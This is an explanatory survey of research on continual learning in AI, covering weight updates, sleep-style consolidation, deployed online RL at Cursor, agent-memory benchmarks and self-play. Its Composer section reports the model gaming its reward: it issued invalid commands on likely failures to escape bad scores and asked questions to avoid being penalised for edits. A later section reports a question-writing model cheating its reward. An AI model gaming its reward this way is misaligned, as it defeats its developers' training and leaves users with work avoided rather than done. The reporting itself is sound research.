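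Very few resets are needed. In the experiment with 100 kinds of picture, the program reset 0.001% of the last layer's 512 units per update, or about one unit every 200 updates. This eliminated the loss of plasticity.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting learning needs a random component in addition to gradient descent, but their results support this less firmly than they suggest. On the two-picture tasks, ordinary training with a penalty on large weights kept improving over at least 5,000 tasks without random resets. The penalty worked less well for the ant, whose network's weights became so small that it could not settle on good behaviour. How much randomness helps therefore seems to depend on the problem.

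The remedy required engineers to change the learning rule. The original networks could not detect or revive dormant units, much as AM could not repair its heuristics. Someone who thinks systems stop developing when engineers stop working on them can count this as another example. Sutton could reply that the new rule contains nothing about pictures or walking and doesn't need to be revised for each new task.

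That reply holds for the rule but not entirely for the experiments, because the researchers chose the rule's settings separately for each problem. For the two-picture tasks, they used the settings with the highest average accuracy over all 5,000 tasks. A system going through those tasks once could not have known which settings would work best.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to large language models. Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic study of them too expensive.

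### Eight methods under different kinds of change

In July 2026, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion weights. They fall into four groups:

| Approach | What changes | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Instructions or notes in the input | GEPA, ACE |
| Supervised training | All the weights, using example answers | SFT, SDFT |
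| Reinforcement learning | All the weights, using scored attempts | GRPO, SDPO |
| Context compression | A small added memory or a limited set of weights | Cartridges, In-place TTT |

SDFT combines supervised training with distillation, which trains one model to match another's predictions. In SDFT, the model learns the new material while its predictions stay close to those of its previous version.

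In the first test, the model trained on using software tools, then on questions about company finances, then on biology, with 500 examples of each. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, learned fastest. It raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of this gain disappeared during the biology stage. SDFT was the only method that ended with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

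Some of the forgetting in this test may be superficial. Each subject required a different answer format, and a correct answer in the wrong format scored zero. A model could therefore seem to have forgotten finance when it was only answering finance questions in the biology format.

The next test used facts that had changed in Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, and a control set of facts that had not. Scores run from 0 to 1. GEPA did best on changed facts, reaching 0.24 in the last period, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26, and SDFT's fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO, which rewards the better answers in a group of attempts, improved on changed facts by an average of 1.6 points without a similar drop on unchanged facts.

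Much of the apparent damage came from the test, in which many of the "changes" were only edits to formatting or wording. When the researchers removed these and gave credit for partly correct answers, SDFT no longer harmed the model's knowledge of the unchanged facts, but it didn't learn the changed ones either. The two reinforcement-learning methods still made progress. SDPO's score rose from 0.17 to 0.22 in the last period, and GRPO reached about the same level.

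Reinforcement learning did badly in another test, where the feedback was noisy. The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. With GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, the model became less accurate on both past and future years. With SDFT, its accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, but with 50 test reports per year, random guessing would reach 62% on a single year about 6% of the time.

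The last test used chains of tasks in web applications. In Gmail, for instance, an agent had to create a label, rename it and apply it to an email. Notes kept by ACE raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Supervised training on a larger model's successful runs raised the 8-billion-weight model's success from zero to 40.0%, but it completed only 6.7% of ten-step chains.

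No method did best in every test, so an engineer would have to know roughly what kind of change to expect before choosing one. Ordinary supervised training collapsed within about one stage at the learning rate that suited SDFT, so the researchers also had to set the rate separately for each method and type of test. The methods might rank differently on a larger model.

### Moving a session into the weights

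If a model has learned something useful in context, training could transfer it to the weights. This would combine the quick learning that supporters of long contexts value with the permanence that Patel thinks only weights can provide.

Patel described one way to do this, on-policy self-distillation, in his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. Suppose an agent has worked for a week with a database that stores some prices in cents and others in dollars:

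1. A bare copy of the model, without the week's context, attempts a task such as adding up a month's sales.
2. The same model with the context reads that attempt. For each token, it calculates how probable every possible next token would have been.
3. Training changes the bare copy's weights to bring its probabilities closer to these. If the bare copy gave a 20% chance to dividing a price by 100 and the model with the context gave 90%, the 20% should rise.

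The error to reduce is:

L(θ) = Σₜ D( p(next token | y₁…yₜ₋₁; θ), p(next token | context, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

The y are the tokens in the bare copy's attempt, θ stands for the copy's weights, and D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. "On-policy" means that the model in training makes the attempts itself, so it gets corrections for mistakes it actually makes.

The method doesn't need a verifier, and it provides feedback on every token, while reinforcement learning often provides one reward for a whole attempt. Training the model to reproduce the week's transcript would be simpler, but Patel points out that people don't get better at a job by memorising everything that happened each day. After the bare copy makes a mistake, the rest of its attempt builds on it, so feedback on the later tokens is less useful. Patel thinks having the model with the context rewrite the attempt from that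 point could fix this.

More basically, each round can teach the bare copy only what the model could already do with the context. Training would also make the agent's errors permanent, such as a wrong conclusion that every price was in cents. In Patel's picture of 2027, the user still checks the work, giving a week of it a thumbs up before the model learns from it.

The July comparison did not test this method, because its version of SDFT matched the model to its own previous weights rather than to a copy with extra context.

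### Sleep

Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, use similar matching to protect what a model has recently learned. Their design extends Google's *Introducing Nested Learning* (2025), in which parts of a model learn at different speeds. One block of weights might update ten times for each update of the next. Updating the faster block can erase what it has stored, so the model periodically stops taking new input and goes through three steps:

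1. Compute: it works out the faster block's new weights but does not apply them yet.
2. Consolidate: it adds a small set of extra weights to the slower block and trains only these. The aim is for a copy with the faster block's new weights to make the same predictions as the model did before the update. The training text comes from the model itself.
3. Update: it applies the faster block's new weights, clears any extra weights that block had collected earlier, and activates the new ones in the slower block.

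This resembles a common account of human sleep, in which the hippocampus stores the day's experiences quickly and the cortex gradually absorbs them.

In a second stage, called dreaming, the model writes practice texts about recent material. A copy of the model trains on each selected text, and the model receives a reward if the copy then does better on a test, which people still have to provide.

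Behrouz and colleagues found that consolidation alone did better than elastic weight consolidation and in-context learning on three text-classification tasks in which new categories kept arriving. With dreaming added, the method solved 80% of a set of visual puzzles, compared with 72.5% for SEAL, an earlier method in which a model writes its own training material. On questions about a passage the model had just absorbed, the method with dreaming scored 48.9% and SEAL scored 46.7%.

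The slower blocks gain weights each time the model sleeps. Because changing a network's size while it runs is difficult, Behrouz and colleagues suggest building the extra weights in from the start and leaving them inactive until needed. Engineers would then set the maximum size in advance, so the model would grow only within their design. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, which presented the method in October 2026, still described language models in use as "largely static".

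Other researchers use the word "sleep" for a method that doesn't change the weights. In *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model pauses and makes extra passes over recent text to refine its KV cache. With three extra passes, a model predicted unfamiliar code as well as an ordinary one that had read 2.39 times as much of it, but the gain lasts only as long as the context.

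### Letting the model choose where to learn

Wang and colleagues leave part of the update procedure to the model. Their self-consolidating model reads a passage and names up to 10 of its 28 layers. A program attaches adapters to those layers, trains them on the passage and merges the result into the weights. (A model can go further and edit its own weights after reasoning about its mistakes, as Faisal (2026) reported in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*.)

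The model first had to learn to choose well. For each of 50 passages, it proposed ten lists of layers, and the program tried every list on a copy of the model and scored the result:

reward = accuracy on the new passage − average loss of accuracy on earlier passages

The program kept the best copy and moved on to the next passage. After the last passage, it trained the original model to prefer the kinds of choices that had scored well. It did all this twice.

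Wang and colleagues then gave the model 100 new passages in sequence, with a few questions about each. They tested it immediately after each passage and again at the end, always without the passage in its input:

| Method | Accuracy right after each passage | Accuracy on earlier passages at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL, one passage after another | 13.7% | 1.3% |
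| Always updating the last 10 layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |
| Self-consolidating model | 35.4% | 20.5% |

The self-consolidating model forgot far less than SEAL did. Even so, it learned each passage and then lost more than it had gained, so by the end it answered fewer questions about the passages than a model that had never trained on them. Its choice of layers helped it absorb new passages but barely affected retention, where a fixed rule did nearly as well.

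The results were better when the model trained on long documents piece by piece and then answered a question about the whole. On the longer documents, it scored 37.0%, compared with 23.0% for ordinary training on one piece after another. An unchanged model with the full document in its context scored 35.5%, but the test had only 20 documents, so the 1.5-point difference is too small to mean much.

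### What companies have deployed

The best-documented network that keeps learning from its users is Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reported that it handled over 400 million requests a day. They illustrate its training with a simple reward: 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if not, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

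0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward is more complicated, but it also comes from which suggestions programmers accept in their ordinary work, so nobody has to label examples. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions per request barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model seems to have learned mainly when not to make a suggestion.

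This is learning in the weights after release, but Patel argues it differs from learning a job. Every request trains the same model towards the same objective, so a lesson can build up over millions of users. One workplace produces far less data, which may be enough for a person but not for gradient descent. Workplaces can also have conflicting requirements. If one company stores prices in cents and another in dollars, training on both pulls the shared weights in opposite directions, as tasks A and B did, unless the input shows which company the model is working for.

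Cursor's regularly updated coding agent, Composer, learns by the same method. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues compared the updated model with the earlier one in tests with users. The updated model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent it 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

Engineers had to keep fixing Composer's rewards. At first they discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a bad score. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it was never penalised for code it did not write. It would have edited far less often if the engineers had not noticed and changed the reward. Composer would therefore fail Javed's test of whether a system keeps improving while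 its engineers are on vacation.

What users teach a model may not survive the next major version either. Cursor says it built Composer 2.5, from May 2026, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the same model it used for Composer 2. If its engineers started again from Kimi's original weights, they would have needed new training to carry over what Composer 2 had learned from users.

Other companies rely more on people. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for its edit suggestions, then tests them on fixed cases, with its staff and finally with a small share of users. The software company MVTec offers factories image-recognition software that can adapt to changes in production, according to Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026).

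Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would come closer to learning a job. Each Composer update currently uses billions of tokens from users, because the feedback is noisy and small batches show little progress. A version for one company would have to learn from much less data or update much less often.

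## Whether agents improve with experience after training ends

Few deployed agents learn from their users' work through updates to their weights, as Cursor's do. An agent with frozen weights can still improve after training ends, either because engineers give it better tools, instructions or software, or because it uses its own experience. Both raise its scores, but only improvement from experience shows that the agent is learning.

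### Gains that engineers add

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed five ways of improving a finished model. Engineers could teach it to use tools, change its prompts, write a program that coordinates several copies of it, pick the best of many candidate answers, or fine-tune it on better data. To compare improvements on different tests, Davidson and colleagues estimated how much more training computation an unimproved model would need to do equally well:

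compute-equivalent gain = C′/C

C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the amount that would produce the same score without the improvement. For example, Toolformer was a model with 6.7 billion weights, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train. Toolformer's gain on those tests, C′/C, was therefore more than 20.

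Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and the extra training typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. Some techniques greatly increased the compute needed to run the model. Choosing the best of 100 candidate solutions had a gain above 26 on a mathematics test but multiplied the compute needed for each answer by about 200. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. Many of the gains were also narrow, such as those from a calculator, which helps only with calculation.

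Under a reset test, none of this would count as learning. If engineers give an agent a calculator, the copy without experience has the calculator too and benefits just as much. Memory tools, such as a notebook, are harder to classify because engineers build the notebook but the agent writes in it. Both copies should therefore have a notebook, and one copy's notebook should be emptied before every task.

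### Measuring what experience adds

Asawa and colleagues made this comparison in June 2026 on 301 problems arranged in six sequences. Agents answered the database questions, fixed bugs in two software projects, used repeated scans to work out which radio channels were in use, estimated patients' survival from a series of medical studies, played poker against opponents with fixed habits, and forecast furniture sales.

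Their measure for comparing such different tasks, the share of its possible improvement that an agent achieves, can be written as:

normalised gain = (reward with experience − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

All three rewards are averages over a sequence. If the maximum is 1.0, an agent that averages 0.4 without experience and 0.6 with it has a normalised gain of one third, because it gained 0.2 of a possible 0.6. An agent that goes from 0.7 to 0.9 also gains 0.2, but its normalised gain is two thirds, because it had only 0.3 left to gain.

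Even a perfect learner would usually score less than 100%. To reach the maximum on the database task, an agent would have to answer every question correctly without any exploratory queries, including the first question about a database it had never seen. The poker maximum comes from a simulated expert who knows each opponent's strategy from the first hand.

### Full context against memory systems

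The highest average gain was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, with its whole history kept in context. The other models were Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4. The researchers ran GPT-5.4 with several kinds of memory, which makes it the best case for comparing them:

| How GPT-5.4 kept its experience | Average normalised gain | Cost of all six tasks |
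|---|---|---|
| Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history in context | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Codex, a coding agent that shortens its history as it grows | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE, which updates a playbook after each problem | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| A notepad that the model edits | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Most of the dedicated memory systems therefore did worse than keeping the full context, and ACE cost more than three times as much. Mem0 is an exception. On Asawa and colleagues' public leaderboard, where the figures differ slightly, it gained 22.4%, against 18.9% for full context.

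The best kind of memory also depended on the task. On the database questions, full context raised Sonnet 4.6's average reward from 0.16 to 0.38, a normalised gain of about 25%. The same model in Claude Code went from 0.21 to 0.55, a gain of 43.6%. GPT-5.4 gained about 36% with Mem0 and about 24% with full context.

Sonnet 4.6 gained from its history mainly by failing less often. A wrong answer to a database question scores zero, and Sonnet often scored zero without its history but usually avoided this with it. These gains therefore don't mean that the agents needed steadily fewer queries.

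Agents often formed a wrong belief early and kept it after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. They could also overreact to feedback. In the sales task, one agent learned from its score that it had overestimated demand in New York, so it predicted that sales of one bed frame there would stay at about 230 a year until 2039. The next round's score suggested that this was too low, so the agent predicted growth of about 16% a year, reaching 580 by 2040.

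In another case, the agent had useful information but didn't apply it. By the fifteenth medical study, it had seen earlier studies that measured family history, education and other traits that the fifteenth didn't. It decided that the 28 patient groups defined by those traits "don't apply here" and gave all of them the same survival estimates.

Experience sometimes made agents much worse. Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the larger of poker's two compulsory bets) over 120 hands when it treated each hand separately, but averaged only 115 with a notepad. The researchers ran each version with memory five times but each version without memory only once, so luck in that single run makes the exact size of the drop uncertain.

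### Written skills and retained context

A longer sequence of tasks gives an agent more chance to turn experience into general methods. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks in each of five fields: law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. After each task, the agent received feedback and could add to or revise a library of written skills for use in later tasks. A comparison copy of the agent started every task with no history and an empty library.

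Experience raised the average score in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and field, counting only tasks on which both copies produced a valid answer. With failed runs included, the average score rose in 13. The average gain was 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 16% of the score without experience.

The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.3-Codex improved most in healthcare, where its average score rose from 0.379 to 0.614. On healthcare questions that required an exact answer, its score rose from 0.321 to 0.857. An agent could make part of that gain by learning the expected answer format from feedback, without learning any medicine. But its score on open-ended healthcare questions also rose, from 0.396 to 0.521, so format is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

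To find out what the written skills contributed, Guan and colleagues added a third version of the agent. It kept the earlier context and feedback but could not write or revise skills. They tested it with two models in three fields:

| What the agent kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.469 |
| Context and feedback | 0.585 |
| Context, feedback and a skill library | 0.582 |

On average, the library added nothing, but its effect varied by type of question. Agents with a library did better than those without one on exact-answer questions in five of the six comparisons and tied in the sixth. They did worse on open-ended questions in five of the six, perhaps because the written procedures kept them too close to earlier solutions.

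GPT-4o wrote more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often. Guan and colleagues think GPT-4o was storing separate lessons from individual tasks instead of combining them into general procedures. A growing library doesn't by itself show that a model is developing through its notes, because most of what it stores may never be useful again.

These experiments also took a lot of human preparation. The researchers used a language model to judge which tasks might help with later ones, put easier tasks first, and had people review the results. An agent at work would rarely get its assignments in a helpful order, with feedback after each one.

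### A head start that fades

Agents in *Continual AutoResearch*, a test from November 2026, had less guidance. They had 30 minutes per task to build a machine-learning model, such as one that forecasts electricity demand, or to find an equation that fitted some data. They could check their work on practice data but could not see their scores on the final test. One copy kept its conversation, files and code from earlier tasks, while the other started afresh each time.

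*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* reports how far the experienced copy was ahead at four points, judged by the best solution it had found so far. The scores run from 0 to 100:

| Agent | 25% of the time | 50% | 75% | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +26.7 | +21.3 | +24.6 | +6.9 |
| Kimi K3 | +44.6 | +26.1 | +13.2 | +1.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +11.4 | +9.5 | +3.5 | −1.2 |
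| Claude Opus 5 | +18.3 | +19.8 | −2.8 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +18.9 | +1.6 | −6.2 | −0.5 |
| Average | +24.0 | +15.7 | +6.5 | +1.2 |

Much of the early lead comes from submitting a working solution sooner. An agent scores zero until it has one, and Kimi K3 took an average of 9.5 minutes with experience and 18.7 without. When the researchers measured time from each copy's first working solution, only Sonnet 4.6 still did clearly better with experience. When they also subtracted the quality of that first solution, every agent with experience did slightly worse than its reset copy. Experience helped agents reach a first solution faster, and helped some produce a better one, but it didn't make them better at improving a solution they already had.

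Sonnet 4.6 was also the only agent whose final submissions were much better with experience, scoring 7.6 points higher on average. The other four agents' results changed by less than a point. Two of the nine task groups, finding equations and forecasting energy data, accounted for almost nine-tenths of Sonnet 4.6's gain.

A head start is still useful when time is short. If two employees produce equally good work by the deadline, the one who had a usable version after ten minutes is easier to plan around. But the reset copy recovered quickly, which suggests that most of what the agents carried over was easy to rediscover.

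Run-to-run variation makes the smaller effects uncertain. The researchers repeated the whole comparison only for GPT-5.6-Sol, and its average lead over the full half hour varied by up to 7 points. That is more than the average lead of either GPT-5.6-Sol (6.1 points) or GPT-5.4 (3.0 points).

In another experiment, on energy forecasting, agents began each task in a new session with only short cards summarising earlier experiments. Some got cards from the same series of tasks, and others got cards from an unrelated series. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both kinds improved the final result by similar amounts compared with no cards, so any benefit may have come more from general working advice than from knowledge of energy data. Specific advice could also do harm. For example, detailed cards kept Sonnet 4.6 using a weaker type of forecasting model.

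### Pass rates without a reset copy

The *Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, is closer to professional work. More than 50 specialists wrote 120 tasks, each with five linked assignments, called levels. In one task, an agent first lists the bug fixes missing from a company's ageing processor design. By the fifth level, it must write a notice for customers, using tests it ran along the way. A submission passes only if it meets every item on a checklist, which averages about 27 items. If an agent fails a level, all later levels of that task also count as failed.

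*Continual Learning Exam* reports that the best of 17 combinations of model and harness, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42.2% of levels with one attempt at each. In a separate run, agents that failed a level were told which part of the checklist they had failed and could revise their work once. In that run, Opus 5 passed 47.7% of levels and completed all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks. The median improvement across the 17 combinations was 5.3 percentage points.

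Neither figure measures learning from earlier tasks, because there was no comparison run with the harness reset before each task. Zhao and colleagues, who built the exam, acknowledge that measuring retained knowledge would require one. A capable model might pass most of those levels without any memory of earlier ones, since it can reread their files, which stay in its workspace. The improvement from feedback is also ambiguous, because a second attempt would fix some failures even without feedback, and correcting one report doesn't show that the agent will write the next one better.

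With feedback, the median agent in Zhao and colleagues' study passed level 2 in 55% of the tasks where it had passed level 1, and level 5 in 80% of the tasks where it had passed level 4. This rise doesn't necessarily show learning, because, as they warn, the tasks still running at level 5 are the ones that suited the agent. Suppose an agent that never learns attempts 100 tasks, with a 90% chance of passing any level in half of them and a 30% chance in the other half. On average, it will pass level 1 in 60 tasks, 45 of them from the easier half. Its pass rate will then be 75% on level 2 and 84% on level 3, because the harder tasks drop out.

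The choice of harness mattered more than feedback. When agents could revise their work, the same six models averaged 28.2% with a harness called Hermes-Agent and 16.8% with one called OpenClaw. Some of this 11-point difference may come from Hermes-Agent making better use of experience, and some from engineering that would help even on the first task. Only a reset test on each harness could separate these two effects.

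### Newer models

The evidence so far doesn't show that newer models learn better from experience. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* found that experience improved the first and final solutions of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol less than those of the older Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The newer models did so well without experience that they had less room to improve. On the *Continual Learning Exam*, three successive versions of Google's Gemini Flash passed 23.5%, 33.7% and 30.7% of levels with feedback. Even these scores, which reflect ability as well as learning, didn't rise steadily.

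The research group Epoch AI used the card game *Earthborne Rangers* to test whether models had become better at learning during play over the previous year. It found no evidence that they had. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they played better from the start.

None of these results include the strongest models of late 2026. In late November, Asawa and colleagues' leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems as in June. Its host site had scores for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on other benchmarks, but not on this one. The strongest models could learn from experience better than these experiments suggest.

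### Longer runs

If an agent keeps developing, its lead over a reset copy should keep growing as it gains experience. In Asawa and colleagues' sales task, Sonnet 4.6 had improved by its third forecast of 12, then stayed at about the same level. Its lead in the radio task grew more steadily as it added channels to its map. But there were only 13 channels, and the researchers made them visible in three stages, so the growth partly followed that schedule and had to stop once the map was complete. On the poker, software and medical tasks, Sonnet's curves with and without experience largely overlapped.

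*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* reports that, on artificial datasets, four of the five agents had a larger lead on every later task than on the first. Because neither copy of an agent has any experience on the first task, this shows that experience helps but not that the benefit keeps growing. The lead on the fifth task may have been no larger than on the second, and no series had more than five tasks.

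Guan and colleagues' sequences were longer, but their main results are averages over all 100 tasks, so they don't show whether a lead kept growing or stayed the same after, say, the first ten tasks. The *Continual Learning Exam* ran all 120 tasks in one series, and agents could keep their notes throughout. Without a reset copy for comparison, a rising pass rate could reflect the order of the tasks.

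None of the four benchmarks shows an agent's advantage from experience continuing to rise over a long run. They also don't show that it must stop rising, since an agent that has learned everything useful about a small database will level off however well it learns. A better test would need hundreds of tasks, with something new to discover throughout, and a reset copy of the agent attempting each one for comparison. Asawa and colleagues kept most of their sequences to tens of problems because longer ones cost more to run and are harder to validate.

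## Whether systems can improve from practice they generate themselves

An agent that has learned everything useful about a small database needs new problems to learn more, and if people have to write them, its growth still depends on people. A system that made its own problems would not run out, but it would also need a way to tell its good attempts from its bad ones. Board games provide both, because a program can play against itself and the rules determine who won.

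### AlphaZero

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described how AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without studying any human games. Its network takes a position and gives two outputs: p, a probability for each possible move, and v, a forecast of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The weights start out random, and three steps then repeat:

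1. Search: before each move, the program simulates many continuations of the game. It favours moves that the network rates highly and moves it has tried less often. The share of simulations that go through each move gives a new set of probabilities, π.
2. Self-play: the program picks moves for both sides using π until the game ends, and the rules give the result, z.
3. Training: gradient descent adjusts the weights θ to reduce this error:

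error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term shrinks as the forecast gets closer to the actual result, and the second shrinks as the network's move probabilities get closer to those from the search. The last term penalizes large weights.

Suppose the network gives a move a 10% chance, but half the search's simulations go through it because it leads to good positions. Training then raises the network's 10% towards 50%. The next search starts from a better guess, so it finds better moves for the network to learn from. Samuel's checkers program also corrected quick scores by looking ahead, but people had to choose the features it scored.

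After four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program full of hand-written chess knowledge. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28 games and drew the rest. It also beat the champion shogi program Elmo 90 to 8, with two draws, and an earlier DeepMind Go program 60 to 40. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, so the network had evidently learned which moves were worth examining. It also discovered the 12 most popular human openings for itself.

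People supplied the rules, the win signal, the network's architecture and the learning rule, as they do for any program that learns a game by self-play. They also supplied more than 5,000 specialised processors and the search method, which includes random noise that makes the program try unusual moves.

Nobody had to revise any of this as the program got stronger. Almost the same settings worked for all three games, though Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each.

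AlphaZero shows that a system can generate its own training examples and correct its own errors if it has a perfect simulator and a reliable final score, but few subjects other than games have either.

### When a model marks its own work

For many of the questions people ask a language model, no rulebook settles the answer. One substitute is the model's own judgement. It answers a question many times, checks its answers, and trains on the ones it thinks are right. This could work if recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the possible benefit, which they call the generation-verification gap:

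gap = accuracy of the answers the model keeps − accuracy of all its answers

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, and when it checks them it keeps 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones. The kept answers are 64% right, a gap of 24 points over the original 40%, and training on them can raise the model's accuracy towards 64%. If the model kept right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero and the training would teach it nothing.

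Song and colleagues collected 128 answers to each question from models of many sizes. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had no gap with nearly every checking method, even though they answered some questions correctly. With some of the more reliable methods, larger models closed more of the distance between their accuracy and a perfect score.

The gap also depended on the subject. A model with 72 billion weights answered 41% of trivia questions correctly, but checking its answers added less than one percentage point. If a model has never learned a fact, it probably can't recognise it either. On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained, even though checking a sudoku is much easier than solving one. Filtering raised the accuracy of one of these models from 9% to 26%.

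When the researchers repeated the process on mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. It fell at about the same rate in models with 7 billion and 72 billion weights. Some of the early improvement came from learning to put answers in the required format. Song and colleagues did not expect indefinite improvement, because the process brings in no new information.

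### Writing the questions as well

A computer can check many programming exercises by running the code, so the model doesn't have to judge them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used this to let a model write its own exercises. Each is based on a program, an input and the output that Python produces. Take a program that doubles every number in a list and adds up the results. For the input [1, 2, 3], the output is 12. The model practises three kinds of exercise:

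- predicting the output from the program and the input;
- finding an input that makes the program produce a given output;
- writing a program that fits examples of inputs and outputs.

The same model writes the exercises and solves them, and it earns a reward for each role. A solution earns 1 if Python confirms it. For a new exercise, the model tries to solve it several times, and the reward depends on how often it succeeds:

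reward = 0 if it always or never succeeds; otherwise 1 − success rate

An exercise that the model solves in two of eight attempts receives a reward of 0.75. Like POET's rule for keeping obstacle courses, this reward rule rejects tasks that are too easy or too hard. The reward is only a rough measure of how much the model would learn, since it is highest for exercises the model nearly always fails.

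Training on these exercises raised the average mathematics score of a 7-billion-weight coding model by 15.2 points, although none of the exercises were ordinary mathematics problems. On the combined mathematics and coding score, the method beat models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples by an average of 1.8 points. Gains in the combined score increased with model size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion weights to 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion.

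The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training. The model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code, and people supplied Python, the three types of exercise and the rewards. Zhao and colleagues also noticed a different model occasionally producing worrying chains of reasoning during this training. Python could check the answers but could not detect this problem, and the researchers called for more work on safety.

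In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a model, a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct, so no separate program is needed to check the answers. The challenger receives the highest reward when about half of the solver's answers match the most common one. They found that after three rounds, a model with 8 billion weights scored an average of 3.81 points higher on tests of general reasoning.

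Majority voting can also reinforce mistakes. If four out of ten answers are right and five share the same error, the vote selects the error and training makes it more common. This probably happens more often as the questions get harder, and the challenger's reward encourages it to write harder questions as the solver improves.

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) reports that gains in several similar systems stall or reverse when training continues for many rounds. It cites research that attributes one such plateau to a question-writing model that found a way to cheat its reward, as one of EURISKO's heuristics did. *R-Diverse* (2026) identifies repetition as another problem. Even if a training program checks that the questions within a batch differ, the model can repeat old questions in later batches. It can also write questions that look different but require the same few skills.

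*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compared self-training with training on true answers. The researchers used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A program can solve these puzzles exactly, so the researchers knew all the answers but could withhold them from the model. Self-training helped at first, then levelled off below what training on true answers achieved. The model could therefore have learned more from better corrections. In the best case, a model with 12 billion weights that criticised and revised its answers over several turns nearly matched training on true answers.

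Later systems try to improve the corrections or bring in new information. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver. *Agent0* gives its models tools because its developers think earlier systems could not get far beyond what the model already knew. *Dr. Zero* (2026) lets its models use a search system to write and answer questions. People don't write the questions or mark the answers, but they still supply the search system, much as they supplied Python for Absolute Zero.

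### New abilities or more reliable ones

Even a large gain from practice may not be a new ability. A model that solves a problem once in fifty attempts can already solve it in some sense, and training may only make it succeed more often. Researchers separate the two with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is:

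pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 5%. After training, it solves the first in 90% and never solves the second:

| | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.5% | 99.7% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

The model has become much more useful to someone who asks once, although it can now solve fewer problems.

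Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Models trained by reinforcement learning outperformed their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when each had dozens or hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training mainly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce.

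Song and colleagues also found that when models trained on answers they had generated and selected themselves, pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k over successive rounds. The researchers suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers, so training removed them along with the wrong ones.

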